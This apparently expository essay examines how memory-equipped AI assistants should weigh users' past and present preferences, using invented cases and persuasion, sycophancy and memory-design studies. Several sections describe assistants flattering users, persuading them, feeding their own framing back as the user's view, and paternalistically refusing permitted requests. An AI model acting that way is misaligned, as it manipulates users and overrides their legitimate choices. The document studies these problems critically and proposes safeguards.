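Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that someone facing a decision that may change her values, such as whether to have a child, should treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves. The value of an outcome is then a weighted average of the values those selves give it. In a description of the project at the University of Bristol, he compares this to combining climate scientists' judgements into a single estimate of future sea level.

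Suppose earlier Alice scores the fast food at −10 and present Alice scores it at +4, with zero for not ordering. These numbers are invented. If earlier Alice has weight w, the assistant should place the order when

−10w + 4(1 − w) > 0

which means when w is below about 0.29. With equal weights, it should refuse. The method shows what the disagreement is about, but it needs a reason for the weights, and it assumes that the two selves' scores are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues add that a user's present preferences may already reflect how much she cares about her other selves, so it isn't clear what the weights should add. They also warn that if she reassesses the weights at every decision, her plans may contradict each other.

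Another approach is to serve Alice's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly. It suits instructions that are only a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix a person's ends with her beliefs about how to reach them. Alice probably cared about her health and thought that a ban on fast food would protect it. If her doctor has since told her that her condition has cleared up, the ban has lost its purpose and the assistant can drop it. If her condition is the same and she is simply hungry, she may still want the ban when she thinks clearly.

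The assistant has to guess what this better-informed person would want, and it can easily attribute its own opinion to her. No user can reach the ideal that some philosophers describe, such as Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who is omniscient. In a more modest version, the assistant could tell Alice any fact she seems to have missed and then accept her decision.

On another account, some things, arguably including health, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) treats prudence as a set of moral requirements towards one's present and future selves. If Alice's meal would put her in hospital, her future self has a strong claim against it, and the assistant has a reason to refuse even if she never gave the earlier instruction. But one burger does little harm, and the pleasure of eating it and the freedom to choose are also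 goods. This account is most convincing when the harm is serious and hard to reverse, but in everyday cases it gives an assistant too easy an excuse to overrule adults.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should aim to follow standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. Everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. A waiter would bring Alice the burger without comment, but a dietitian she had hired to keep her on a diet would at least object. Alice gave her assistant some of the dietitian's duties when she told it to refuse her, but she can also dismiss a dietitian. A reasonable standard might require the assistant to remind her of that instruction once and then do as she asks, unless she had agreed to stricter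 terms.

This proposal would let Alice know the rules before she relied on them. But people haven't yet settled what they expect from an assistant that acts as a secretary in the morning and a coach in the evening. Those negotiating the standards would also have to reopen the argument about how much present wishes and lasting welfare should each count.

### When people ask to be held to an earlier decision

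With her first instruction, Alice tries to bind her future self, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens. People have good reasons to do this even when their values don't change. Suppose Alice gives the pleasure of a meal a value of 6 and the later damage to her health a value of −10, and halves the value of anything that isn't happening today. On the day, the meal is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so she orders it. Her values are the same a week earlier, but both the pleasure and the damage are then in the future, so the meal is worth 3 − 5 = −2, and she asks the assistant to refuse.

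The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of reversal in 1955. As Carroll and colleagues summarise him, a person who foresees it can either find a way to commit herself or make only plans that she will actually follow. Thomas Schelling later studied how people enforce rules on themselves, such as when they try to stop smoking. They often turn to someone else for help. An AI assistant could be an unusually reliable enforcer because it won't get tired of refusing, but only if Alice can't switch it off. An assistant that its user can't switch off is a much greater problem than Alice eating a burger.

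These studies concentrate on cases where the person should fairly clearly resist. Parfit describes a harder case, in which a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks. His new view isn't a passing craving, and he may have thought carefully about it. His wife may still feel that she made her promise to the younger man and that the older one can't release her from it.

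In Parfit's case, the younger man's claim is as strong as it can be because he foresaw the change, named it and obtained a promise. Most instructions to an assistant have none of these features. Even when they do, the person may have learned something since, and enforcing the promise means treating whatever he has learned as corruption. The risk of lock-in is therefore greatest when the earlier self regards any future disagreement as proof that something has gone wrong.

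A sensible arrangement would protect the user from an impulse but still let her change her mind. Some casinos let gamblers ban themselves for a fixed period, and staff don't lift the ban on the night someone asks. Alice could choose a waiting period when she gives the instruction. If she asked for fast food on Friday evening, the assistant would refuse, but it would lift the ban if she asked again on Saturday after lunch. A craving will often have passed by then, so a second request would more likely reflect a considered decision. The assistant should also let her set an end date, and it shouldn't stop her from ordering the meal elsewhere. If she had never agreed to a delay, the assistant would be making its own decision about her diet by imposing one.

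### What Dana's January request commits the assistant to

Dana, an invented user, gave no such instruction. In January she asked the assistant for help with campaign letters, and it wrote them. She didn't ask it to keep her opposed to nuclear power or to refuse other kinds of help later.

If the assistant serves present preferences, it was right to help Dana in January, but it need not follow that request in September. It knows that she now wants a briefing, but not what she now thinks of nuclear power. On Pettigrew's view, Dana's January views may still count for something, especially if the campaign was central to her life. That could justify including her earlier concern about waste, but an accurate briefing would include it anyway.

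Dana's informed preferences depend on whether her opposition rested on a factual mistake or a value. If it was a mistake, she might not have wanted the letters had she been better informed, and the assistant should have corrected her in January. Either way, she needs accurate information in September.

An account of her good that doesn't depend on her preferences offers little guidance on which side she should take. It gives the assistant a reason to help her understand a decision that affects her town. It might also be a reason to protect her new job by steering her away from campaigning, which would seriously intrude on her political life. The norms of an assistant's role are a better guide. Someone who drafts letters for a campaigner hasn't joined the campaign, and the assistant can treat the letters as a finished job.

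ParetoUD can give surprisingly bad results here. Both Danas might prefer an accurate briefing to none. But if Dana now supports the reactor, her January self might prefer her to arrive at the meeting unprepared, and the rule would forbid even an accurate briefing. Her January self could reasonably want her cause to win, but that doesn't entitle her to keep her later self ignorant. To set her objection aside, the assistant has to judge which preferences should count, and ParetoUD was appealing because it seemed to avoid such judgements.

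Suppose instead that Dana had added in January, "Don't let me go soft on this." That would resemble Alice's instruction, but a political opinion differs from a craving because Dana may have changed hers after learning something. If she asked for help supporting the reactor, the assistant could honour the instruction by reminding her of her January reasons in her own words. It shouldn't refuse to help or leave out evidence to keep her to her earlier view. If its own answers had helped change her mind, her present approval would be weaker evidence that it was serving her well, but that still wouldn't justify arguing her back to her old view.

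## Checking whether the system caused the change

The assistant can't tell how much weight Dana's present approval deserves without knowing whether its own answers produced it. Whether her view has changed is a separate question. In this invented case, two of Dana's three summer remarks repeat the assistant's phrases. The repetition makes it less certain that she has changed her mind, but if she has, it makes it more likely that the assistant played a part.

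### How much an echoed remark should count

The earlier calculation started from a probability of 0.15 that Dana had come to support nuclear power, and treated each remark as three times likelier to come from a supporter than from an opponent. That is too generous for the two echoes. An opponent who has just read a phrase in an answer is more likely to repeat it than one who hasn't, so the phrase does less to tell the two apart. Suppose each echo is only 1.5 times likelier from a supporter, which is an invented figure like the others. The odds are then

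0.176 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.19

which is a probability of 0.54. The result depends heavily on the discount.

| How the two echoed remarks count | Probability that Dana now supports nuclear power |
|---|---|
| Each three times likelier from a supporter | 0.83 |
| Each 1.5 times likelier | 0.54 |
| 1.5 times likelier, but counted once | 0.44 |
| No evidence either way | 0.35 |

The third row applies if Dana took both phrases from one answer. She might well use the second phrase after picking up the first, whatever she thought, so the second phrase adds almost no evidence of her views.

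An experiment on writing assistants supports some discounting of opinions that people express with an assistant's help. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that argued for one side. The suggestions shifted the opinions in the posts by about half a standard deviation, but the writers' answers in a later survey by only about 0.2. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since judges labelled the posts sentence by sentence and the survey used a single question. Even so, anyone who took the posts as a record of the writers' views would have overestimated how much those views had changed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*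 (2026) examines the same problem from the reader's side, in a set of studies with 2,939 writers of political paragraphs.

To give less weight to remarks that echo its own, the assistant has to keep a record of what it said, or at least of the phrases it introduced. It can then check whether a new remark reuses one of those phrases and whether the user had used it before. A match doesn't prove that Dana is echoing the assistant, because she also hears the industry's language at work. The assistant should also look at what she added. If she repeats that reactors keep the grid steady and then describes a night when one shut down and her team struggled to replace its output, the example is her own, and the remark deserves more weight than a bare repetition.

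The 0.54 is the total probability that Dana now supports nuclear power, for whatever reason. The calculation doesn't separate changes the assistant caused from changes with other causes, so it would give 0.54 whether the assistant caused nine in ten such changes or one in ten.

The difference the assistant made to Dana's view is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what she would have thought that summer without it. That difference can also mislead when either of two causes would have been enough to change her view. Suppose the assistant's explanation convinced her in July, but her colleagues would have convinced her by September anyway. In September she holds the same view she would have held without the assistant, even though its explanation is what convinced her. Since an assistant mostly can't know what difference it made, it should keep any estimate of that difference alongside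 a record of what it told her, which it can know.

### How an answer comes back as a fact about the user

In Dana's case, the loop might run like this:

1. In June she asks how a grid copes with a windless week. The assistant answers that reactors are "the backbone of supply" and doesn't mention storage or imports from neighbouring grids.
2. In July, while asking about something else, she writes that the region needs a backbone of supply.
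3. The system saves an entry: "Sees nuclear as the backbone of supply." The entry doesn't show where the phrase came from.
4. In August she asks how the region should prepare for winter. With the entry in its context, the assistant starts with reactors and again leaves out storage and imports. Dana has now met the same frame twice, and her next remark is more likely to repeat it.

The benchmarks on stored views have already covered the last two steps. Systems often drop the context of a claim when they save it, and models then follow the saved entry.

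For the first step, there is some evidence of what a slanted answer omits. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. An exploratory analysis in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. Even if every sentence in such a reply is fair, the user may come away considering a narrower question.

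The mirroring can also look like outside confirmation. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports an argument by Dohnány and colleagues that sycophancy may lead a user and chatbot to amplify each other's beliefs. This is a hypothesis, mainly about delusions and other harmful thinking, and Dana's case is much milder.

### What a single session does to people's views

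The best evidence is for the second step, in which the user adopts the assistant's view as well as its wording. Jakesch and colleagues found that 45 per cent of people who had written with an assistant favourable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Few noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of people whose own view the assistant supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose view it contradicted.

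A later study by some of the same researchers used questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. People's views moved towards the assistant's even when they accepted none of its suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. So searching for echoes can miss the assistant's influence. The assistant's answers may also have influenced Dana's third remark, even though she used her own words, but the remark is still good evidence of what she now thinks.

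Cheng and colleagues tested advice instead of political opinion. In their live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with one of the two chatbots. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Because the experiment compared two chatbots, it doesn't show how much either one changed people's initial views. Some of the difference may come from the other chatbot making people less certain they were right. The researchers also asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, on which people's judgements could easily shift.

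The largest effects come from AI systems that try to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, talked about it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In the first experiment, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the policies and been paid to research them.

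| Experiment | People | Exposure | Difference in views | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 | A writing task of about six minutes | About 0.2 standard deviations | Same session |
| Study reported by Science News | Over 2,500 | A short essay with slanted suggestions | Almost half a point on a five-point scale | After the essay |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 800 | Eight turns | 1.03 points on a seven-point scale | Same session |
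| Hackenburg and colleagues | 2,782 in the follow-up | Conversations lasting about 14 minutes | 12.9 points out of 100 | Immediately |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same 2,782 | No further conversation | 1.9 points out of 100 | 5 to 10 months later |

Only the last row indicates how long such effects last. About a seventh of the original shift remained (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3 points). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable donations, the AI's effect on a new decision was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

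Given these results, if the assistant mentioned reactors favourably once in June, the effect on Dana's view in September would probably be small, and smaller still because nobody had instructed it to persuade her. But an assistant with memory can repeat the same favourable framing every few weeks, before the last effect has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues note that real-life effects may depend on how often people talk to AI. Their experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, or whether people stop responding to an argument they have heard before.

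### What months of use add

Longer trials have mostly measured outcomes other than users' positions on public questions. The controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues list, which lasted three to twelve weeks, tracked outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy with a chatbot, dependence on it and how people saw their relationships. Participants also drop out, and those who know that researchers are logging their chats may behave differently than they otherwise would.

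*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of what happens when the loop keeps running. In its model, an AI system and a group of users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes observations and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to the users. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, but it partly reflects her own earlier belief, so she counts that belief twice.

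Whether this does lasting damage depends on trust. Let λ₁ be how heavily the AI weights each user's stated belief and λ₂ how heavily each user weights the AI's, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. With n users, the group never settles on the true value if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, this happens as soon as both weights exceed 0.1. At or below the threshold, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth.

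A single user and her assistant are at less risk. With n at 1, the product of the two weights has to exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other's belief beyond its stated confidence. But the pair can still become much too sure of themselves. If both weights are 0.9, Qiu and colleagues' equations imply that each side eventually claims about ten times the precision that its own observations justify, although pooling the two sets of observations would justify only twice as much. Discounting echoed remarks amounts to lowering λ₁, the weight that developers control, which weakens the loop.

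The model concerns beliefs about a fact, such as what it costs to keep a reactor running. But the conversation can change Dana's attitude to nuclear power, so her attitude isn't a fixed quantity that observations gradually reveal. The double counting therefore applies to her case more readily than the threshold does.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority. The authority was also a language model, and it had learned its opinions from the simulated people. On one topic, the simulated people began in two opposing camps and had almost converged after 200 rounds. This shows that the feedback loop can make language models converge, but they may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

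Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. After the release of new versions, the diversity of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, although in some cases it rose over time. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different people or different tasks, and a drop in diversity across a population doesn't show whether any one person changed her mind.

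Experiments have shown that a short exchange can change people's views, and benchmarks have shown that stored views shape an assistant's answers. But none of the studies described here tested the whole loop by following real users for months while an assistant stored the views it had taught them to express and used them in later answers.

### When an influenced view is still the person's own

Even if the assistant could establish that it had changed a user's mind, that alone wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong. A student who believes that longer prison sentences are the best way to reduce crime might read the studies her tutor gives her, argue with them, and drop the belief. A man who isn't sure he was right to stop speaking to his brother might lose his doubts after his AI assistant tells him every week for six months how perceptive and strong he is. Both people were influenced, but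 only the second change seems objectionable.

Philosophers have explained the difference in several ways. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes the desires that move people from their desires about those desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. We can extend this distinction to opinions by asking whether someone who reflects on her new view is glad to hold it and act on it. The student passes this test, but so does the flattered man, who is grateful to the assistant for giving him clarity, because flattery has shaped the judgement he uses when he reflects. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments likewise trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its replies more highly and were keener to use it again.

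John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) looks at how the desire arose. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to that process, provided nothing impaired her ability to reflect. The student knew that her tutor had picked the readings, and she didn't mind. If the man saw six months of the assistant's compliments together, he might feel that it had manipulated him.

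He might also read them and conclude that the assistant had simply understood him. Christman's last condition covers this case in principle, because months of flattery may have impaired his reflection, but someone has to judge whether they did. The test can also reject a good change. A proud man might resent learning that a political opponent's argument changed his mind, even though the argument was sound and he now accepts its conclusion.

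In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of essays on AI, Nora Ammann argues that a change of values is illegitimate to the extent that it comes from influence that undermines a person's ability to shape her own values. The student can still challenge her tutor and look for opposing studies. The man has had months of replies that hardly mention his brother's side, and he has grown less inclined to look for it. This seems the most useful test for a developer, because an outsider can partly check whether the assistant raised other views and whether it discouraged the man from asking anyone else. The difference is still one of degree, since a school also limits what its pupils read and the man can close the app whenever he likes.

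One finding complicates all three tests and makes even the student's case less clear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had made things up was only very weakly related to how much of what they heard was false. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A user persuaded by good evidence and one persuaded by many dubious claims may therefore describe the experience in the same terms, and both would sincerely endorse the result. Deciding which of them had learned something requires checking the claims and what the assistant left out.

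The assistant should record the user's current view whatever the check finds. If flattery convinced the man, he is still convinced, and recording otherwise would be wrong. But the assistant can also note how the view arose, so that it doesn't later cite his certainty as independent support for what it told him.

### What developers can do about it

**Balanced evidence** addresses the problem at the first step. If the June answer had covered storage and imports as well as reactors, Dana would have had less reason to adopt a one-sided frame, and any echo of it would have done less harm. Shorter answers may help too. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length, written at human speed, its advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. But shorter answers give less to a user who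 wants a thorough explanation. Balance depends on someone's judgement of which considerations matter, so it reduces the assistant's influence without removing it.

**Disclosing past framing** would give a user what she needs to apply Christman's test herself. The usual disclosures seem to do little, though. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a person did not significantly change its effect. According to Science News, a disclaimer like the familiar warning that chatbots make mistakes didn't protect people from slanted suggestions either.

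Both notices were general, however. Dana could act on a specific one, in which the assistant told her that in June it had called reactors the backbone of supply and left out storage and imports, and then supplied what was missing. Neither experiment tested such a notice. It would be tiresome at the end of every answer, so the assistant should keep it for requests where the earlier framing matters.

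**Comparison between users** is the only one of these safeguards that measures influence. Developers could switch memory off for a random group of users, or randomly vary how answers frame a subject, and later survey everyone's views. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a lasting difference in their views would be the effect of the memory or the framing. Switching memory off wouldn't measure the assistant's overall effect, because both groups still talk to it.

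Such an experiment has to be large. Suppose people's views on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an invented but plausible figure. Developers would then need about 2,700 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 1.9 points, the difference that remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. The result would be an average, so the framing might still not have affected Dana at all. The experiment would also call for users' consent, because it would be an experiment on their political opinions. Few people outside the companies could run it, because outsiders have limited insight into how providers configure their assistants and what the overall effects are, as *Playing with the dials of belief* points out.

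**Penalties on induced shifts** build the concern into training. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually maximise a form of real-time reward, as Carroll and colleagues point out, with engagement such as clicks as the score. An earlier paper by Carroll and three co-authors, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), proposed a remedy for the resulting incentive to change users. Developers first train a model on past data to predict how users' preferences would develop under a given recommender. They then predict how the same preferences would develop under a recommender they consider safe, and subtract a penalty for the difference. In simplified form, the system maximises

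engagement − c × (distance between the two predicted sets of preferences)

where developers choose c. A larger c makes the system more cautious about changing people and less free to pursue clicks. The paper tested the idea on simulated users, whose real preferences the researchers knew.

An assistant's developers don't know their users' real preferences, so they would have to measure shifts from what users write, which brings back the problem of echoes. The system would be penalised if Dana repeated a phrase without changing her mind, but not if it changed her mind without affecting her wording. Training could therefore favour a system that changes people in ways the measurements miss. The penalty also depends on which recommender counts as safe, and it applies to correcting a user's mistake as much as to causing one unless developers add a way to tell them apart.

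Of the four, balanced evidence is the best place to start, since it is useful even if the assistant had no influence. Comparisons between users can then show whether balanced evidence was enough. A penalty is harder to justify for an assistant until developers can measure people's views much better than they can now.

### The objection from teaching

An assistant that must avoid all influence can't tell a user that her figures are wrong or explain a subject well enough to change how she sees it. Users often ask for such help, and many would find an assistant useless without it.

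Avoiding influence can also be harmful. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns what he wants at the start and optimises for that. If he begins by endorsing unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may go on encouraging them, even though he would eventually have questioned them himself.

One approach is to limit how the assistant may influence the user, but not what the user ends up believing. The assistant may offer evidence and arguments, as a tutor does, but it may not flatter, make things up, or omit points against its case. This isn't quite enough, because a long series of true and relevant points can still overwhelm someone who has no time to check them. Teachers deal with this by slowing down and inviting objections, and an assistant can do the same.

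Another reply is based on consent. A student who enrols in a course agrees to let it change what she thinks about the subject, although she can't know what she will come to believe. When Dana asked in June how a grid copes with a windless week, she agreed to learn about grids, which may well affect her opinion of reactors. She didn't ask the assistant to influence that opinion over the following months. Her consent therefore covers the June explanation much better than it covers the August answer, in which the assistant returned to its own framing because it had mistaken it for hers.

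The objection is a good reason to reject a rule that forbids all influence, or a penalty on every shift in the user's views. It doesn't justify a loop in which the assistant treats the effects of its own influence as independent evidence of what the user thinks. A good teacher who hears a pupil repeat her phrase doesn't take it as proof that the pupil agrees, or plan the next lesson as though the pupil had thought of it first.

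## Asking the user, and letting them correct the record

Asking a user is often the quickest way to find out what she thinks, but a question takes her time, and its wording can influence her answer. The companies behind the main assistants also let users read and change what an assistant has stored, so a user can correct a mistake without waiting to be asked.

### When a question is worth the interruption

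An assistant should ask the user which view they hold if the expected loss from acting on the more likely one is greater than the loss from interrupting them. The expected loss is the probability that the user doesn't hold that view, multiplied by the loss from wrongly assuming they do.

In the invented case of Dana, the most cautious count of her summer remarks left a 0.35 chance that she had changed her mind about nuclear power. Suppose a wrong guess carries a loss of 10 and asking a question carries a loss of 1. If the assistant keeps treating her as an opponent of nuclear power, its expected loss is 0.35 × 10 = 3.5. That is more than the loss from asking, so it should ask. If a wrong guess carries a loss of only 2, the expected loss is 0.7, and the assistant should go ahead without asking.

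Less cautious counts of the same remarks gave higher probabilities, but they lead to the same decisions.

| Probability that Dana has changed her mind | Expected loss if a wrong guess costs 10 | Expected loss if a wrong guess costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.54 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.83 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

If asking the user has a loss of 1 and a wrong guess has a loss of 10, asking is better at any probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If a wrong guess has a loss of 2, asking is never better, because even a fifty-fifty guess has an expected loss of 1. So the assistant can decide whether to ask with a rough idea of how much a wrong guess would hurt, without settling how far to discount the user's remarks that echo its own words.

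The assistant can write the September briefing without knowing Dana's view. But she might then ask for a three-minute speech to give at the meeting, and a speech usually takes a side. If the assistant picks the wrong side and Dana first reads the speech on her way in, she may not have time to fix it.

One mistake may also be worse than the other. Suppose that giving an opponent a speech in favour causes a loss of 20, and giving a supporter a speech against causes a loss of 4. Even if the probability that Dana is now a supporter is 0.54, the safer guess is that she is still an opponent, because the expected loss is 2.2 rather than 9.2. The assistant should then compare the loss from asking her with the smaller figure, so if asking causes a loss of 1, it is still better to ask.

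*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in a more general form. The value of a question is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. The assistant asks the question with the highest value, if that value exceeds the user's effort in answering. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action.

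Dong and colleagues tested this rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one test, a correct guess about an animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10. The rule scored 14.14, while the best version of a simpler method, which ignores this difference in stakes and asks until the model is confident enough, scored 11.49. But the researchers set the penalty for each question themselves, whereas a real assistant has to guess how much a particular user minds being asked.

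### When the user can correct a draft

A user who reads a draft before using it can reject a wrong guess with little effort. The system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares asking first with acting and then receiving a correction, and it often finds that asking adds nothing. If Dana will read the speech at home the night before, the penalty for a wrong guess may fall from 10 to 2, and the assistant can send a draft without asking first, as long as the draft states at the top which side it takes.

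Letting users correct the record works only for mistakes they can see. Dana would notice at once if a speech took the wrong side, but she might never notice that a briefing had left out the cost of repairs because of an old entry in memory. The assistant therefore shouldn't slant an answer towards a guess just because the user could correct it later.

In a test on household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than a system that always asked. A language model played the users, so the test doesn't measure how much real people mind the questions. Ordinary reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, asked for fewer clarifications as the researchers increased the models' reasoning effort.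 Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a model will know when to ask just because it thinks for longer.

### How to word the question

Here are four ways the assistant could ask Dana.

| Wording | Problem or advantage |
|---|---|
| "You're still against nuclear power, right?" | Makes agreement the easiest answer |
| "You seem to have come round to nuclear power. Shall I update that?" | Presents the assistant's guess as something she has shown |
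| "In January you told me you opposed nuclear power. Is that still your view, has it changed, or are you undecided?" | Reminds her of something she really said and leaves every answer open |
| "Should the speech argue for the extension, argue against it or set out both sides?" | Gets what the task requires without asking what she believes |

The last wording is best for the speech. With it, Dana doesn't have to explain her politics to the assistant. It also works if she is speaking on someone else's behalf, so her answer is only weak evidence of her own view. The third wording is better when the assistant needs to correct the record.

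Evidence on such wordings comes from panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly. Interviewers who ask each question afresh tend to record too many changes, so many surveys first remind people of their previous answer. Jäckle and Eckman (2016), in *Is that still the same?*, compared questions to follow this reminder in two British surveys and one German one. In the first British survey, "Has that changed?" produced many more reports of change than "Is that still the case?", but some people who reported a change then gave the same answer as before. In the German survey, the "still" wording produced more reports of change. A balanced question that offered both possibilities gave results close to those for "still".

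Jäckle and Eckman also checked the German answers against official records of jobs and benefits. The answers matched the records on change in 85.4 per cent of cases, with no significant difference between wordings. But when a job or benefit had continued, people reported this more accurately after "Is that still the case?" or "Has that changed?" than when interviewers asked afresh. Jäckle and Eckman found no sign that people said yes just to save effort, and they recommend the "still" wording.

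That recommendation may not apply to opinions. People usually know whether they have a full-time job, but someone who is unsure about nuclear power may settle on whichever view the question makes easier to express. For an opinion, the balanced wording seems safer, with "undecided" as a third choice.

A reminder can also do harm when the record is wrong. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, studied a processing error in another German survey. Interviewers told 393 households that they had been receiving a welfare benefit at the previous interview, although the households had reported that it had ended. A large proportion did not correct the mistake, especially those with a complicated history of benefits. Eggs and Jäckle also cite an American survey in which only a third of 610 people corrected an outdated reminder. Some of the others may have been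 right to accept it because their more recent answer was the mistaken one.

The assistant should remind Dana of what she said in January, not of a conclusion it has drawn since. If it inferred that she supports nuclear power and asked whether she still does, she might say yes out of politeness or haste. The assistant would then store its own guess as her confirmed opinion.

### The cost of asking again and again

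One question about a stance may help with many later requests. If each wrong guess carries a loss of 2, the expected loss on a single request is 0.7, too little to justify asking. Over five similar requests, the expected loss adds up to 3.5, so asking once at the start is worthwhile if Dana's view is likely to stay the same throughout.

But the burden of answering questions also adds up. If an assistant holds 50 entries about a user and checks each one every month, it will ask her more than one question a day. She may start to agree with everything or stop using the assistant. Political questions may bother her more than others, because she might reasonably wonder why the assistant is asking. A sensible assistant would ask only when a request depends on the answer, save the date with the answer, and not ask again without new evidence. If she declines to answer, it should accept that.

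Timing also affects how disruptive a question is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right (2026)* cites research by Adamczyk and Bailey showing that the outcome of a task depends on when an interruption comes, and work by Mark and colleagues that measured the burden of recovering from a badly timed one. The assistant should ask Dana about the speech when she requests it, not while she is halfway through editing it.

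### What ChatGPT lets users see and change

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of saved memories, which the system wrote during conversations in response to strong cues, such as a user telling it to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added "dreaming", a background process that draws on many past chats and needs no such instruction. At first this only supplemented the list. The version OpenAI announced in *Dreaming* in June 2026 is the basis of a new memory system, which keeps updating its memories as time passes. For example, after a user's trip to Singapore, the system updates the note that she is going there to say that she went.

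Users can read a summary of these memories, correct it and give instructions about which topics ChatGPT should raise. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, a list of sources may also appear below an answer, showing which past chat, saved memory, file or email contributed to it. Users can mark a source as not relevant. For someone in Dana's position, this list could be more useful than the summary, because it would show that a January conversation had affected a September briefing.

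OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's memory recalls facts, follows preferences and stays current. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5 per cent in 2024 to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2 per cent the year before to 75.1 per cent.

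These scores come from tests that OpenAI designed and ran on its own product, and its announcement describes the questions only through examples. A rise from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent is a large improvement if the questions are representative, though the system still gets about a quarter of them wrong. The announcement's main example of staying current is a trip that ends on a known date. Opinions have no set end date, so a system could do very well on such questions and still miss Dana's change of mind.

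### What Claude and Gemini do

Claude's older memory was a summary of the user's past chats, updated every 24 hours. Anthropic has since replaced it for most users with separate topic entries that Claude writes during a conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can edit or delete each entry themselves, or tell Claude in a chat what to change. An entry about one topic is easier to check than a long summary. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that users lose the pause at the end of a chat, when they might have decided that the conversation wasn't worth keeping. Without that pause, Claude could also save a remark about a changing view before the user has finished qualifying it.

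The same update, in August 2026, changed how Claude handles sensitive subjects. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude doesn't store users' politics, religious beliefs, health or similar matters by default. A user can choose to include them, and Claude then displays a notice each time it saves one. It doesn't go back and save what she said before she turned the setting on. If she later turns it off, Claude removes the sensitive entries. Claude doesn't store some information, such as criminal history and immigration status, even if she asks it to.

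In August 2025, Google's Gemini began to draw on users' past chats by default, at first only in some countries. Users can turn this off, or open a temporary chat, which Gemini doesn't use to personalise later answers.

### Leaving politics out of memory

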